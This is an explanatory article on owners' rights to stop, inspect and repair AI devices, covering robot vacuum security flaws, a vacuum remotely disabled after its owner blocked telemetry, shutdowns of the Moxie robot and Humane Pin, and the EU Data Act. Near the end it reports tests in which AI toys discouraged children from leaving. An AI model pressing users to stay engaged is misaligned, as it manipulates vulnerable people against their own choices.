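# Consumer rights to disable, inspect and repair AI devices as a safety measure

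## What an owner can control in an AI device, and why it bears on safety

Consumer rights to disable, inspect and repair AI devices are the legal and practical powers that let owners switch off a device that runs artificial intelligence (AI), find out what it does and fix it. These devices include robot vacuums, voice assistants, partly automated cars and, more recently, humanoid robots for the home. No single law grants these rights. Where they exist, they come from repair statutes, security rules for connected products, copyright law, product liability law and the licence contract that the owner accepts to use the device's software.

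Campaigners have mostly defended these rights as a matter of property. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the American consumer groups Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) complained that companies were using software to erode people's right to own what they buy. The same rights can also be defended on safety grounds. A machine with motors, cameras and a link to a distant server can hurt or spy on the people around it, and its owner is often the nearest person who could intervene. How much the owner can do depends first on how the machine is built.

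### The parts of an AI device

An AI device senses its surroundings with sensors such as cameras, microphones, bumpers or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Firmware, the software inside the device that runs its hardware, collects the sensor readings and drives the motors. Between those two steps, a model, which is a program that has learned from examples, picks out things like a sock on the carpet or a spoken request. A small model can run on a chip in the device. The large language models that hold a conversation usually run on servers belonging to a supplier or to the vendor, the company that makes the device or runs the service behind it. The device sends the owner's words to those servers and waits for a reply. The owner gives orders with buttons or a phone app, and in many products the app reaches the device only through the vendor's servers, even when the phone is in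 the same room.

An AI device sends its vendor telemetry, which is data about the device's use and surroundings. The vendor sends the device over-the-air updates, which are new software delivered over the internet and can change what the device does overnight.

A robot lawnmower has most of these parts. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the Hookii Neomow, which carries a camera, lidar, satellite positioning and a small Linux computer. It sent its position every 30 seconds and operating data every five seconds, and it held 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of its owner's property. It also had its own mobile-phone modem, so an owner who cuts off its Wi-Fi has not disconnected it.

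Some devices also need the vendor's servers or permission to keep working, a design called a software tether. Consumer Reports and its allies use the term more broadly, for any use of software to control or limit a device after its sale. A tethered device works only as long as somebody pays to support it. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) lists a cloud back end, app upgrades and cybersecurity work as necessary support, which must continue for years after the buyer's single payment.

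### A robot vacuum without its servers

Neato robot vacuums relied on cloud servers that their owners did not control. The German company Vorwerk bought Neato in 2017, closed the brand in 2023 and promised to keep the servers running for another five years. In October 2025 it announced that it would shut them down, about three years early, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. Vorwerk said the old system could no longer meet newer security standards and regulations.

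According to Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025), pressing the button on the robot once still starts a run through the whole house. Vacuum Wars, a review site, lists the functions that were lost: the phone app, remote start, schedules, voice assistants, stored maps, no-go zones and software updates. The last two matter for safety. No-go zones let the owner keep the robot out of chosen places, and without them the owner has to close doors instead. Without updates, any flaw in the firmware stays there, although a robot that no longer connects to a server is also harder for a stranger to reach.

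Independent software did not help. Home Assistant, a program for running household devices from many vendors, connected to Neato robots through Neato's cloud, so the connection stopped when the cloud did. Home Assistant's *Neato cloud is about to be disabled* (2025) had warned of this. Owners petitioned for open-source software so they could keep the robots running themselves. In April 2026, Vorwerk instead offered a free replacement vacuum to European customers who had bought a Neato since May 2023 and had actively used the cloud features.

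A vacuum is a mild case, because owners mostly just need to start it and let it clean. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, tells owners that they need neither Wi-Fi nor the app, and KTLA reports that the buttons work offline to start or pause the vacuum, clean one spot, or send it back to the dock. When iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reassured readers that, at worst, their vacuums would lose the app and cloud services but keep cleaning.

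Other products depend more heavily on the network. *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices*, a 2019 study of home devices' network traffic, found that some, including the Hive thermostat, failed without a connection even at tasks that seemed to need only local information. In *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?*, Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues (2024) tested 41 popular devices and found that the phone app could not control 21 of them over the home network alone. Guidelines from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, call for devices to keep working when the cloud fails. Lazzaro and colleagues explain that this matters for safety, since someone who cannot easily reach a smart oven, because of a disability or the oven's location, may be able to turn it off only by phone. Their count covers only phone control, though, so some of the 21 devices may still have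 a working physical switch.

### Five questions, and a sixth

Neato's owners kept some powers and lost others, so it makes sense to ask about each power separately.

1. Can the owner stop the machine at once? A button on the body that cuts the motors is the plainest way. A stop command that has to travel through a phone and a distant server may come late, or never.
2. Can the owner turn off the AI and keep the rest? A driver can usually switch off automated steering and drive on. In a robot vacuum the navigation is the AI, and little remains without it. Disabling a device can mean either this or stopping it altogether.
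3. Can the owner disconnect the machine and keep using it? For a Neato the answer is yes, with the losses above. For a lawnmower with its own modem, even the disconnecting is difficult.
4. Can the owner see what the machine does and sends? A fairly skilled owner can record traffic on the home network and learn where it goes. Encryption protects that traffic from eavesdroppers and, by the same means, hides its contents from the owner.
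5. Can the owner mend or replace its parts and software? A spare motor may fit and still not run, if the device uses parts pairing, software that rejects components the vendor has not authorised. Replacing the firmware is harder still, as the Neato petition shows.

The sixth question is who else holds each of these powers. The vendor nearly always holds several, and some vendors can disable a machine remotely. A remote operator, who watches or steers the machine from elsewhere, may hold others. An attacker who breaks into the device or the vendor's servers can take over whatever powers the legitimate holder had. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that flaws in a range of Ecovacs vacuums could let an attacker rewrite their software by sending malicious updates.

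An intruder can also take over the ability to stop a device. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another let an intruder cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. The Vision 60 is not a consumer product, but a home robot that receives its stop command over Wi-Fi could fail in the same way.

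### The safety argument

The claim that owner control makes people safer rests on three premises. They are independent of one another, and each has a serious objection.

**A person on the spot can stop harm fastest.** *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest kind of stop, one where anyone can see the hazard, nobody needs permission to press the button, and stopping is generally safe. A small robot pushing against a toddler looks like a similar case. The vendor's support staff would be slower to respond because they would first need to learn of the problem.

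Perez also had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In about 80 per cent of those, nothing stopped the system. For physical harm, there were 64 cases in which a stop was possible but did not exist, and 51 of them lacked the technology rather than the legal authority. This is weaker evidence for more off switches than it seems, because 18 of the 51 concerned chatbots and similar systems. In two of Perez's own examples, a Tesla that drove under a trailer and a security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall, the missing technology was the ability to detect the hazard in time. The database is also a poor source of successful stops, because cases in which an owner stops a device before anyone is hurt seldom make the news.

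The objection is that the person nearby may not act, may lack the means to, or may do damage by stopping the machine abruptly. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man who was caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, although there was a marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez also imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. A mechanical switch would solve the child's problem, but it would not have helped the man on the escalator.

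**When many outsiders inspect a device, they find faults that the vendor misses or hides.** In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their live cameras and floor plans, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI fixed the fault within weeks and later paid him $30,000.

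SharkNinja was slower. A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others, and reported it on 1 March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the company played down the severity, by his account, and missed the July date it had promised. The fix came only after he published. Both men found these faults by working on their own machines.

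AI is adding to the scrutiny that devices receive. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot security firm Alias Robotics, used the firm's AI tool to find 38 flaws in three consumer robots, with human operators guiding the work. They also read this result as a warning. It supports the objection to wider inspection that attackers have the same tools and that finding a flaw does not fix it. Vendors make a similar point when they resist opening their software to outsiders. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws in a new public database of robot weaknesses had confirmed evidence of a fix.

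**When owners each control their own devices, one vendor or intruder can do less to the whole fleet.** In a day of watching one region of Amazon's cloud, tokay0 counted about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of them responded to a harmless probe. He took control only of his own machines, but the others used the same channel. Every Hookii mower also carried the same login details, which gave access to the 267 robots then online. If a vacuum took commands only from its owner, over the home network, a stolen key would expose only one household.

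However, central control also lets a manufacturer repair all its devices at once, while owners left to themselves often repair nothing. SharkNinja made its fix in the cloud, so owners didn't have to install anything. By contrast, when the industrial robot maker Universal Robots issued a patch for a serious flaw, TechRadar pointed out that it would have no effect until each customer installed it. The problem is worse with old equipment. Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices* describes a Chinese hacking effort that exploited Cisco and Netgear routers still running after their support had ended. Local control also needs protection. Of the 20 devices that Lazzaro and colleagues could control over the home network, 15 were vulnerable to an attacker who recorded a command and played it back.

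The Shark episode supports both the premise and the objection, because the danger and the fix came through the same servers. It is a stronger argument for letting owners disconnect a machine or refuse a command than for making each owner responsible for its security. An owner who disconnects ends the vendor's remote access but also loses its fixes, and whether that is a good trade depends on how well the vendor looks after its servers.

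### Machines in the home and models in data centres

All of this applies to machines in people's possession, but most recorded AI harm happens elsewhere. The incident database consists largely of deepfakes, misinformation and biased classification. Only 81 of Perez's 1,213 cases, under 7 per cent, involved physical harm from a system acting largely on its own, the kind of harm a person standing next to a machine might interrupt.

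An owner also cannot switch off a model that runs in a data centre. A customer who distrusts such a model can stop using it, but it will keep running for everyone else. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had restored access by 1 July. The government and the company made those decisions between them.

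Many home devices are only partly under their owner's control. If a talking robot gets its answers from the vendor's servers, its owner can cut the power to the robot itself and perhaps replace its battery, but cannot inspect or repair the model that produces the answers.

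## A robot vacuum disabled after its owner blocked its data traffic

Engineer Harishankar Narayanan's iLife A11 vacuum stopped working soon after he blocked it from sending data to its vendor's servers. Those servers were still running, whereas Neato's vacuums lost functions because their vendor closed its servers. Narayanan described the incident in a 2025 blog post. *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, published by Tom's Hardware, is based on his account.

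Narayanan was curious about how the vacuum worked, so he monitored its traffic on his home network. It was constantly sending logs and telemetry to the manufacturer, which he said he had never agreed to. He blocked the telemetry servers but left the firmware and update servers reachable. The vacuum cleaned as before for a few days, then would not turn on.

He sent it for repair. At the service centre it started normally and the technicians found nothing wrong. Back at home it ran for a few days and failed again. After several rounds of this, the centre told him the warranty had run out and stopped accepting the machine.

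Narayanan then took it apart. He built his own connectors and wrote small programs to test the components, which all worked. He got into the vacuum's computer without a password through a debugging port, which engineers use during development. There he found software that allowed remote access to the machine, and a log that recorded a command at the time the vacuum had stopped. He reversed the change he believed the command had made and restarted the vacuum, and it ran. He now uses it offline.

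By the end he could inspect the machine, repair its software and run it without the vendor. He could do this largely because of a security failure, since the port should have been locked. If the A11 had been better protected, he might never have learned why it stopped.

### Who or what sent the command

If Narayanan reported the log accurately, it establishes only that the vacuum processed a command at about the moment it failed, that its parts were sound, and that undoing a change in its software made it work again. These facts rule out a dead battery or a burnt-out motor.

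Narayanan inferred that iLife had disabled the vacuum because he had blocked its data collection. The order of events supports him, and so does the vacuum working at the service centre but failing again at his home. According to Narayanan, the technicians re-enabled the vacuum by resetting its firmware, then tested it on a network that let all its traffic through. When it returned home, his filter blocked its data collection again.

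An automatic rule is a more plausible source of the command than an employee. A server might detect that a vacuum keeps requesting updates but never sends telemetry, classify it as faulty or tampered with, and shut it down. Such a rule would act again after every repair, which matches the pattern of failures. An employee could have sent the command by hand through the remote-access software, but someone at iLife would have had to notice that one vacuum among a great many had stopped sending data, and notice it again after each repair.

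The shutdown may also have been unintentional. A vacuum that repeatedly fails to reach a required server may become unable to start. The logged command is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because devices often receive commands as replies to their own routine requests. The update servers that Narayanan left unblocked could have sent such a reply.

Narayanan did not claim to know whether someone had deliberately punished him or an automatic rule had disabled the vacuum, and he thought the result was the same for the owner. But the cause matters for safety. If a rule disabled the vacuum, iLife could change that policy or at least disclose it. If a failed check disabled it, any A11 might stop when a router drops the wrong traffic or a server goes down, and iLife might not know. Blocking the same servers for a second A11 would be a cheap way to learn more. The evidence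 so far is one owner's account of one machine, and iLife does not appear to have responded publicly.

Remote disabling can be useful, for example when a vendor discovers that a batch of batteries can catch fire and stops those machines before most owners have heard of the problem. The A11 case is troubling because Narayanan received no warning or explanation, and the technicians evidently could not see the cause either. Most owners in his position would have thrown the vacuum away. Owners who hear of the case may leave telemetry on even if they object to it.

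### Faults in Ecovacs and DJI vacuums

Other people who inspected home robots found that strangers could also control them. In August 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke presented flaws in Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) lists eleven models or model ranges that they examined. Some had equipment well suited to spying. The Deebot X1, for example, has a camera and an array of microphones, according to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked*. The researchers also found that a person who had sold a vacuum and deleted their account could still access the vacuum, so the new owner was sharing control without knowing it.

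Ecovacs had received a warning in December 2023. After the talk, it first told customers that they need not worry excessively, then said it had overlooked the researchers' emails and promised fixes. Two months later, a reporter tested whether an ordinary buyer's vacuum could be hacked, for the Australian press investigation *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (October 2024). The buyer, Sean Kelly, had chosen the company's flagship Deebot X2 because he expected the best security money could buy. With Kelly's permission, the reporter, who did not know how to hack, enlisted Giese, and they reached the vacuum's camera. Ecovacs later released updates for some models. The CISA advisory on Ecovacs credits Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson with reporting the flaws it describes, including an encryption key that outsiders could work out, which CISA rated 6.3 out of 10 for severity.

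The fault that Sammy Azdoufal found in DJI's Romo vacuum was in DJI's servers. The fullest account is Sean Hollister's February 2026 report for The Verge, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In a live demonstration, Azdoufal's laptop collected more than 100,000 messages from DJI devices in nine minutes. He had access to over 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. Hollister gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. Azdoufal, who was in another country, could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

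DJI wrongly told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed Hollister thousands of vacuums reporting in. DJI then explained that its patch of 8 February had missed some of its servers and that a second patch, on 10 February, had fixed the rest. Owners did not need to do anything. A separate flaw, which let someone view a Romo's video without its security PIN, was not fixed until late February, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

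Credit for the discovery is disputed. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says that its own routine review found the fault in late January, that two outside researchers reported it afterwards, and that there is no evidence of misused data. Azdoufal doubts DJI's account of the internal review. DJI was slightly less reassuring in its statement to The Verge, where it attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, with a handful of possible exceptions.

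Neither encryption nor certification had prevented any of this. The Romo encrypted its traffic, but that protected the data only on its way to the server. Anyone the server wrongly accepted could read it there. An owner watching the home network, as Narayanan did, would have seen an encrypted connection to a cloud server and no sign of trouble. The Romo held several security certificates from 2025. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists one for the European consumer-device standard EN 303 645 and a top rating from the testing company UL Solutions, whose assessment involved attempts to break in. Those certificates covered the product, but the failure was in a permission check on DJI's side.

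The vacuum's AI had not failed either, but the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) records the case in a monitor of AI incidents because the machines use AI to navigate. Whether the AI failed hardly matters to the people in those homes, since a stranger could have watched through the same cameras the vacuums used to avoid obstacles.

Robot vacuum security varies between vendors. Hollister also reported on tests by South Korean government agencies in 2025, which found that hackers could watch the camera feed of a Dreame X50 Ultra and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal vacuum. Samsung and LG models scored well, and a Roborock did fine. Shoppers can hardly tell which vacuums are secure, so there is reason to let outsiders test them.

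### How AI coding tools change the skill required

Until recently, this kind of inspection took unusual patience. Giese had spent most of a decade taking robot vacuums apart, and Narayanan, an engineer, had to make his own hardware. Even with free tools, many owners give up. In an online discussion of Narayanan's post, *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, people recommended Valetudo, software that lets many vacuums run without the vendor's cloud. One of them had installed it on one vacuum but left a second permanently offline because they lacked the skill and time to unlock it.

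Azdoufal works on AI strategy for a holiday-rental company and does not consider himself a security professional. His coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, did much of the slow work of deciphering an undocumented system and writing a program to communicate with it. He still had to recognise that the replies came from other people's homes and decide what to do about it.

Someone else also had to check the result. Hollister first thought the AI might have invented the robots, so he supplied a serial number that Azdoufal could not have known. An owner who asks an AI tool why a vacuum stopped working may get a confident but wrong explanation, and will seldom have someone like Hollister to check it.

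Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* also warns that attackers can use these tools. But that weakens the case for keeping devices closed, because vendors can no longer hope that few people will have the skill to inspect them. Secrecy now mostly holds back the people who would have reported what they found. The law may also hold them back, since breaking a digital lock to inspect one's own device can violate copyright law in the United States.

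### What the EU Data Act would have offered

Narayanan wanted to know what data his vacuum was sending, and then to stop the transmission. The European Union's Data Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), deals with the first of these. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025. The law's aim is economic, so any benefit to safety is a by-product. The summary in the European Parliament's *Data Act* describes a fairer division of the value of data and an internal market for it.

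The Act covers connected products, which collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate it, so a robot vacuum plainly qualifies. Its owner has a right to "product data", meaning data generated by using the machine that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable over a network, through a cable or on the device itself. The right also covers data from a related service, such as the phone app. If the owner cannot access the data directly, a simple electronic request obliges the vendor to supply whatever is readily available, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains. "Readily available" means data the vendor lawfully has or can lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort. The vendor must provide the data free of charge and at the same quality as its own.

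For an A11 in the EU, that would include the telemetry Narayanan saw leaving his home. For a Romo, it would include much of the data Azdoufal's laptop collected. Every three seconds, each Romo reported details such as the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had travelled and the obstacles it had met.

It is less certain whether the Act covers camera footage. According to the law firm overview *The New EU Data Act* (2024), the Act excludes content that a user records or transmits, along with the data a device generates in the process. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also exclude information that a vendor derives from the raw data with complex proprietary algorithms. That exclusion could matter a good deal for AI devices. The Act would cover the distance readings from a vacuum's sensors, but probably not the conclusions a vendor draws about the household from months of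 those readings.

A stronger duty applies to products that reach the EU market after 12 September 2026. Manufacturers must design them so that users can access the data by default, easily, securely, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. Eduverse's *Access by design and the user data-access and sharing rights* reproduces the provision. Manufacturers must provide direct access only "where relevant and technically feasible", and vendors will no doubt argue about what that phrase means. The design duty doesn't cover older machines like Narayanan's, but their owners can still request the data.

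Before a sale, the seller must also tell the buyer what kind of data the product can generate, roughly how much, where the product stores it, and how to retrieve or erase it. The provider of an app or other related service must disclose whether the data contains trade secrets and how to complain to the authorities, according to the text that DATUREX publishes. If these rules had applied to iLife when Narayanan bought his vacuum, he might have learned about the telemetry from a product page rather than by monitoring his network.

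The right has two main exceptions. First, the vendor and the user may agree by contract to restrict access where it could undermine the product's legal security requirements and so seriously harm people's health, safety or security. A vendor who refuses data on this ground must notify the national authority. Second, to protect trade secrets, the vendor can insist on confidentiality measures, then withhold the data if the user rejects or breaches them. It can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite those measures. It must give its reasons in writing, and the user can challenge them.

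Even without the exceptions, the Act would probably not have helped Narayanan find out why his vacuum stopped working. It grants access to data that the machine produces in use, but not to the program that runs the machine. He found his answer in a log and in altered software. The log might count as product data, since the A11 had been sending logs to its manufacturer. But once he had blocked the telemetry servers, iLife may never have received the entry that recorded the shutdown, in which case it could not have given it to him. He would have needed to read it on the device, and the Act does not require older machines to allow that.

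The Act also does not protect someone who investigates as Azdoufal did. Because he lives in Barcelona, he would be entitled to his own Romo's data. But the Act forbids users from exploiting gaps in a vendor's technical protections to obtain data, with no exemption for people who intend to report the gaps. Finding such faults is still mostly left to vendors and volunteers, although manufacturers have also had reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced.

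The largest gap is that nothing in the Data Act itself forbids a vendor to sell a vacuum that stops working when its owner blocks the traffic. The owner's right to a copy of the telemetry does not stop the vendor from collecting it. The Act does require a contract with the user before a vendor may use non-personal data from the product, but the vendor usually writes that contract, and the owner accepts it when setting up the machine. Personal data comes under the EU's general data protection law, which gives people some grounds to object. The rules may also change. By October 2026, when FIGIEFA held its event *One year of the Data Act*, EU legislators were considering amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

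DJI has since shown that a vacuum can work without the traffic. It announced a Local Data Mode with the Romo 2 in September 2026, and Engadget wondered in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026) whether the company hoped to win an exemption from a recent US ban on robots. The setting cuts the app's connection to the internet and keeps photos and video off outside servers. In *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, Wilmot (2026) reports that navigation and obstacle avoidance still work. When the mode launched in October, it was available only on the Romo 2, not on the model that Azdoufal had exposed.

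## AI companions and wearables that stopped working when the vendor closed

A robot vacuum can clean without its vendor's servers because its navigation computer is on board. A device sold mainly for conversation can do much less without them, because its words usually come from a language model in a data centre. Two American start-ups, Embodied and Humane, shut down products of this kind within three months of each other, leaving owners with working hardware that had almost no use.

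### Moxie, a robot for children

Embodied sold Moxie, a small robot with an expressive face, for $799. The company aimed it at children aged five to ten and marketed it as a trusted companion for talking about their interests and emotions, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. Language models in the cloud produced what Moxie said. Its main safeguard, KidFilter, also ran in the cloud. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* describes it as a program that checked each conversation for prohibited topics. Parents changed the robot's settings through an app, which also stopped working when the company closed.

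In early December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Its *Closing FAQs* told owners that their Moxie robots would probably stop working within days, but it could not give a date. Embodied's terms of service let it end the service at any time without warning, and it described the notice it did give as a courtesy. It offered no refunds, but said that if the company or its assets were sold, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Customers who had borrowed money to buy one had to contact their lender about the loan.

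Embodied also ruled out any offline use, saying that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". But on 20 December its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, announced that former members of the technical team were writing OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on a home computer. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* noted that each robot first needed one more over-the-air update, which only Embodied's servers could deliver. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the finished program, said those servers would close by 30 January 2025. A family that had already put the robot away could easily have missed the deadline.

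OpenMoxie restores many of the robot's functions. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project with its instructions, lists daily missions, reading and a workout among the things that work. Some newer activities, such as Story Maker, are missing. Owners can also set the robot's schedule, remove activities their child dislikes and write simple conversations, none of which they could do under Embodied. But they need a computer on the home network to replace Embodied's servers, some patience with a command line, and a paid OpenAI account, because the robot relies on OpenAI's servers to turn the child's speech into text and produce the replies.

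### The Humane AI Pin

Humane's AI Pin was a small wearable computer with a camera and a projector, which some people hoped would replace the smartphone. It went on sale in April 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month. Its voice assistant depended on Humane's servers, which in turn used several outside models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as the journalist Sage Lazzaro (2025) noted in *The downfall of AI startup Humane*. Humane also supplied the mobile connection, and owners could not switch the Pin to another carrier.

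On 18 February 2025 Humane told AI Pin owners that its servers would close at noon Pacific time on 28 February and that it would then delete their data. Gruber (2025) quotes the notice at length. Only people whose Pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024 could get a refund, which they had to claim by 27 February. Humane also refunded the unused part of subscriptions, according to PetaPixel's *Humane's AI Pin is Dead and All Devices Will Stop Working* (2025). After the shutdown the Pin could no longer make calls, send texts or answer questions. The only offline feature Humane named was the battery level.

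The Pin came with a one-year warranty, and no Pin was a year old when the servers closed. The warranty was still little use to owners because it excluded software functionality, even for software embedded in the product, and any loss of access caused by Humane ending a customer's account. It would cover a faulty battery, but replacing the battery would not make the Pin work again.

Humane's investors and staff did better than its customers. HP (2025) agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, its engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications. HP did not take over the Pin business, and its announcement did not mention Pin owners. Consumer Reports estimated that refunding 8,000 Pins at full price would have cost $5.6 million, under 5 per cent of what HP paid. 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) reports that roughly 10,000 Pins were sold, and refunding all of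 them would have cost about $7 million.

Humane published no counterpart to OpenMoxie, so outsiders had to break into the Pin themselves. The developer Adam Gastineau spent about 400 hours on PenumbraOS, software that lets other programs run on the Pin. It was so unstable when it came out in June 2025 that he warned everyone except developers not to use it, according to *Adam Gastineau Looks to Bring Humane's Ai Pin Back From the Dead*. PenumbraOS now runs Humane's original software with a copy of Humane's server. A second community project, which mefogle documents in *OpenPin*, provides plans for a home-made connector that attaches the Pin to a computer using magnets, screws and a circuit board.

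PenumbraOS gains access to the Humane Pin through a known security flaw that lets any program install itself with system-level permissions. Narayanan got into his vacuum similarly, through a port that its maker should have locked. If Humane had kept the Pin's software fully patched until support ended, the Pins might have remained unusable.

### What would have kept the devices usable

A company that plans ahead can build in a local mode, which keeps some functions running on the device. Moxie was closer to having one than Embodied's notice suggested, since OpenMoxie relies heavily on software that was already inside the robot. Free conversation is harder to run locally, because a model small enough for a robot's own chip talks less well and a better chip raises the price of every unit. A writer with an autistic son argued in AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*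 that Moxie's closure was a reason to prefer AI that runs on the device. But a company already in trouble is too late to start, because the engineers who could build a local mode are about to lose their jobs, and a product that works without the cloud gives customers less reason to subscribe.

A vendor can publish a server program later, and OpenMoxie shows that a few people can produce a usable one in weeks. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release 'Moxie' Robots* notes that closing companies rarely try to do this. One likely reason is that the program may contain code the vendor has no right to give away. Another is that a buyer may pay less for technology that anyone can download. Embodied risked a lower price by releasing OpenMoxie while it was still looking for someone to take over Moxie.

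Unlocking the bootloader costs even less. The bootloader is the small program that starts a device, and a locked one refuses to run software that the vendor has not signed. A last update could remove the lock. However, the lock protects against malicious software, which is particularly important in a robot with a camera in a child's bedroom. Lantronix's *Embodied*, a supplier's account of the project, lists secure start-up and secure updates among Moxie's requirements. A thief or a previous owner could install spyware on an unlocked robot as easily as a parent could install OpenMoxie. Requiring someone to hold down a button on the robot to unlock it, and erasing its stored data at the same time, would reduce that risk. Unlocking also doesn't provide replacement software, which somebody still has to write, as Gastineau's 400 hours suggest.

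Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it if the vendor fails. Business customers often insist on this. The fees are modest, but the deposit is of little use unless the vendor keeps it up to date and includes the build instructions and signing keys, which a struggling company may neglect to do. Escrow also would not have covered the models that Embodied and Humane rented from other companies.

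Setting money aside is the only remedy that helps an owner with no technical skill. The money could pay for refunds or another year of servers. This is also the hardest remedy for a start-up to provide, because investors expect their money to be spent on growth. The money has to be held in a trust or an insurance policy that the company's creditors cannot reach, because they can claim money in the company's own bank account.

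Insolvency law seldom gets a failed vendor's code released or keeps its servers running. In a US bankruptcy, the person in charge must raise as much as possible for creditors. A failed AI company's code and patents may be its most valuable remaining assets, and publishing them would give away something that could be sold. The company can also drop burdensome contracts, such as a promise to run servers, leaving the owner with a claim for damages that ranks behind secured lenders and often pays very little. Consumers get limited priority for deposits on goods or services they never received, which might help someone who prepaid a subscription but not someone whose robot arrived and later stopped working. Bankruptcy law also lets software licence holders keep using the software and enforce an existing escrow agreement, but few consumer contracts contain one, and the vendor doesn't have to keep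 hosting or updating anything.

A sale outside bankruptcy can leave owners no better off. A buyer normally takes on a company's obligations if it buys the whole company, but may avoid them if it buys only the assets. Consumer Reports argues that HP's purchase might fall under an exception for deals that amount to a merger, because HP took the operating system and the leadership and left practically nothing behind. It wants the law to make the buyer of a connected product's technology responsible for the people who own the product. One objection is that such a rule would deter buyers, and a failed company that nobody buys has even less for its customers. That objection is reasonable against a duty to run servers for years, but weak against a refund worth a twentieth of the price.

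US consumer protection law may give owners some leverage. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission looked into Nest Labs, which had cut off a $300 home hub that was still on sale eighteen months earlier. The agency took no formal action, partly because Nest refunded everyone. Embodied, by contrast, said it could not afford refunds. Rules that require vendors to state a support period at the time of sale at least tell buyers what they are risking, but they don't ensure that the vendor will have the money to keep its servers running.

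### Why a dead device can be a safety problem

The safety case for owner control is mostly about being able to stop a machine, but these owners could no longer keep their devices running. A robot that has stopped working can't hurt anyone or spy on them, so the link between the closures and safety is looser than it was for the vacuums. It is strongest where people rely on a device for protection. An owner who carried a Pin in place of a phone had ten days' notice before losing a way of calling for help.

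Moxie's closure mainly caused distress. One father wrote that to a child it felt like the death of a family member. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes a video in which an owner tells Moxie that she loves it, and the robot says it loves her too and asks for a special memory to share before they part. Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure. These anecdotes do not establish lasting harm, but the attachment was part of what Embodied was selling. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, concluded that AI toys create attachment by design. Only 22 per cent of the parents it polled wanted AI toys to serve as companions, and 56 per cent explicitly did not.

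Attachment also affects whether people use the off switch. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group's research arm. When testers said they had to go, two AI toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. A parent can easily switch off such a toy but may hesitate if the child is crying.

A more ordinary danger is the lack of security fixes, which affects revived devices more than dead ones because they are back online. On a Pin running PenumbraOS, the flaw that gave the owner access may also give it to others. Embodied promised no patches for robots running OpenMoxie and left owners responsible for operating them safely. The OpenMoxie instructions recommend a reasonably secure home network with a firewall. They also include one developer's server configuration, which accepts connections without a login,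 and warn that this is generally a bad idea.

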